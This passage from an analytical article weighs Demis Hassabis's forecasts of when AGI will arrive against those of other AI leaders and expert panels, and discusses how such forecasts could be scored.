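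New ideas also take time to become working products. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. At that pace, an idea needed for AGI by the end of 2030 would already have to be published, and Hassabis doesn't claim to know which one it is. He told Fridman in July 2025 that AI systems could make step-by-step improvements but that none had clearly shown it could make a leap like the transformer, so he couldn't yet count on AI to find the idea.

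The gaps are probably not independent, though, since continual learning might also improve a model's memory and planning. If one advance closed all five, the chance of AGI would be p rather than p⁵. Ideas also spread faster now. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and its main rivals had their own within six months. Reasoning then dropped off Hassabis's list, which suggests that at least one of the five gaps could close in the time he allowed. But closing one gap in five in nearly two years is slow if the rest have to close by the end of 2029.

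Hassabis's forecast is also hard to judge without his probabilities. On 20VC he said he had "a probability distribution around the timings", according to Versolexis, but he has given only a few points on it. If 2030 ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by then gets a penalty of 0.25 under the formula above, and one who gave 69 percent gets 0.48. Hassabis's 2026 statements support either figure. He could settle this by giving his probability of AGI by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035.

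Hassabis has seen models and results that outsiders haven't, but this probably gives him months rather than years of foresight. He can tell from an unreleased model what the public will soon be using, but not when someone will have a new idea. Insiders also disagree too much for inside information to settle the question. Sergey Brin saw the same internal research and picked the other side of 2030, and Amodei, who has similar access at his own company, gives much earlier dates.

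Hassabis also deserves some credit for building a company around an early date for AGI, but less for predicting it consistently. Around 2010, DeepMind's founders were planning for 20 years, while experts in surveys gave dates of 2040 or 2050. Experts' estimates have since moved a long way towards the founders'. But the only dated public record from that time is Legg's, and Hassabis himself was saying "many decades" five years later.

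The best defence of Hassabis's forecasts is that they have usually been more cautious than his rivals'. In 2025 TIME called his estimate of five to 10 years "a rather pessimistic view" for his industry. In April 2026 he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, but that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the next year, The Decoder reported. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, predicted in 2017 that AGI would arrive by 2019 or 2021, according to Sherwood News. However, in April 2025 Hassabis called it "ultra-short" to expect AGI by the end of Trump's presidency in January 2029, and the earliest date in his own October 2026 forecast falls before then. His reputation for caution is therefore a slightly weaker reason to trust the October forecast.

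In October Hassabis was using the same horizon as Amodei had 21 months earlier, in January 2025, when Amodei said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. Kanchwala, who notes Amodei's forecast, adds that the two men's definitions differ. A year later Amodei still expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields in 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. Sam Altman, by contrast, talks as if AGI has already been reached. Yet less than two years earlier the heads of these companies had made fairly similar forecasts, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* They have watched much the same progress since, so changing definitions probably explain some of the gap. Sutskever's current range is 2030 to 2045, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, Fast Company Middle East reported.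 Hall disputed Hassabis's date with him in person in July. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution within a decade, so the typical panellist either expects AGI later than he does or expects it to change much less.
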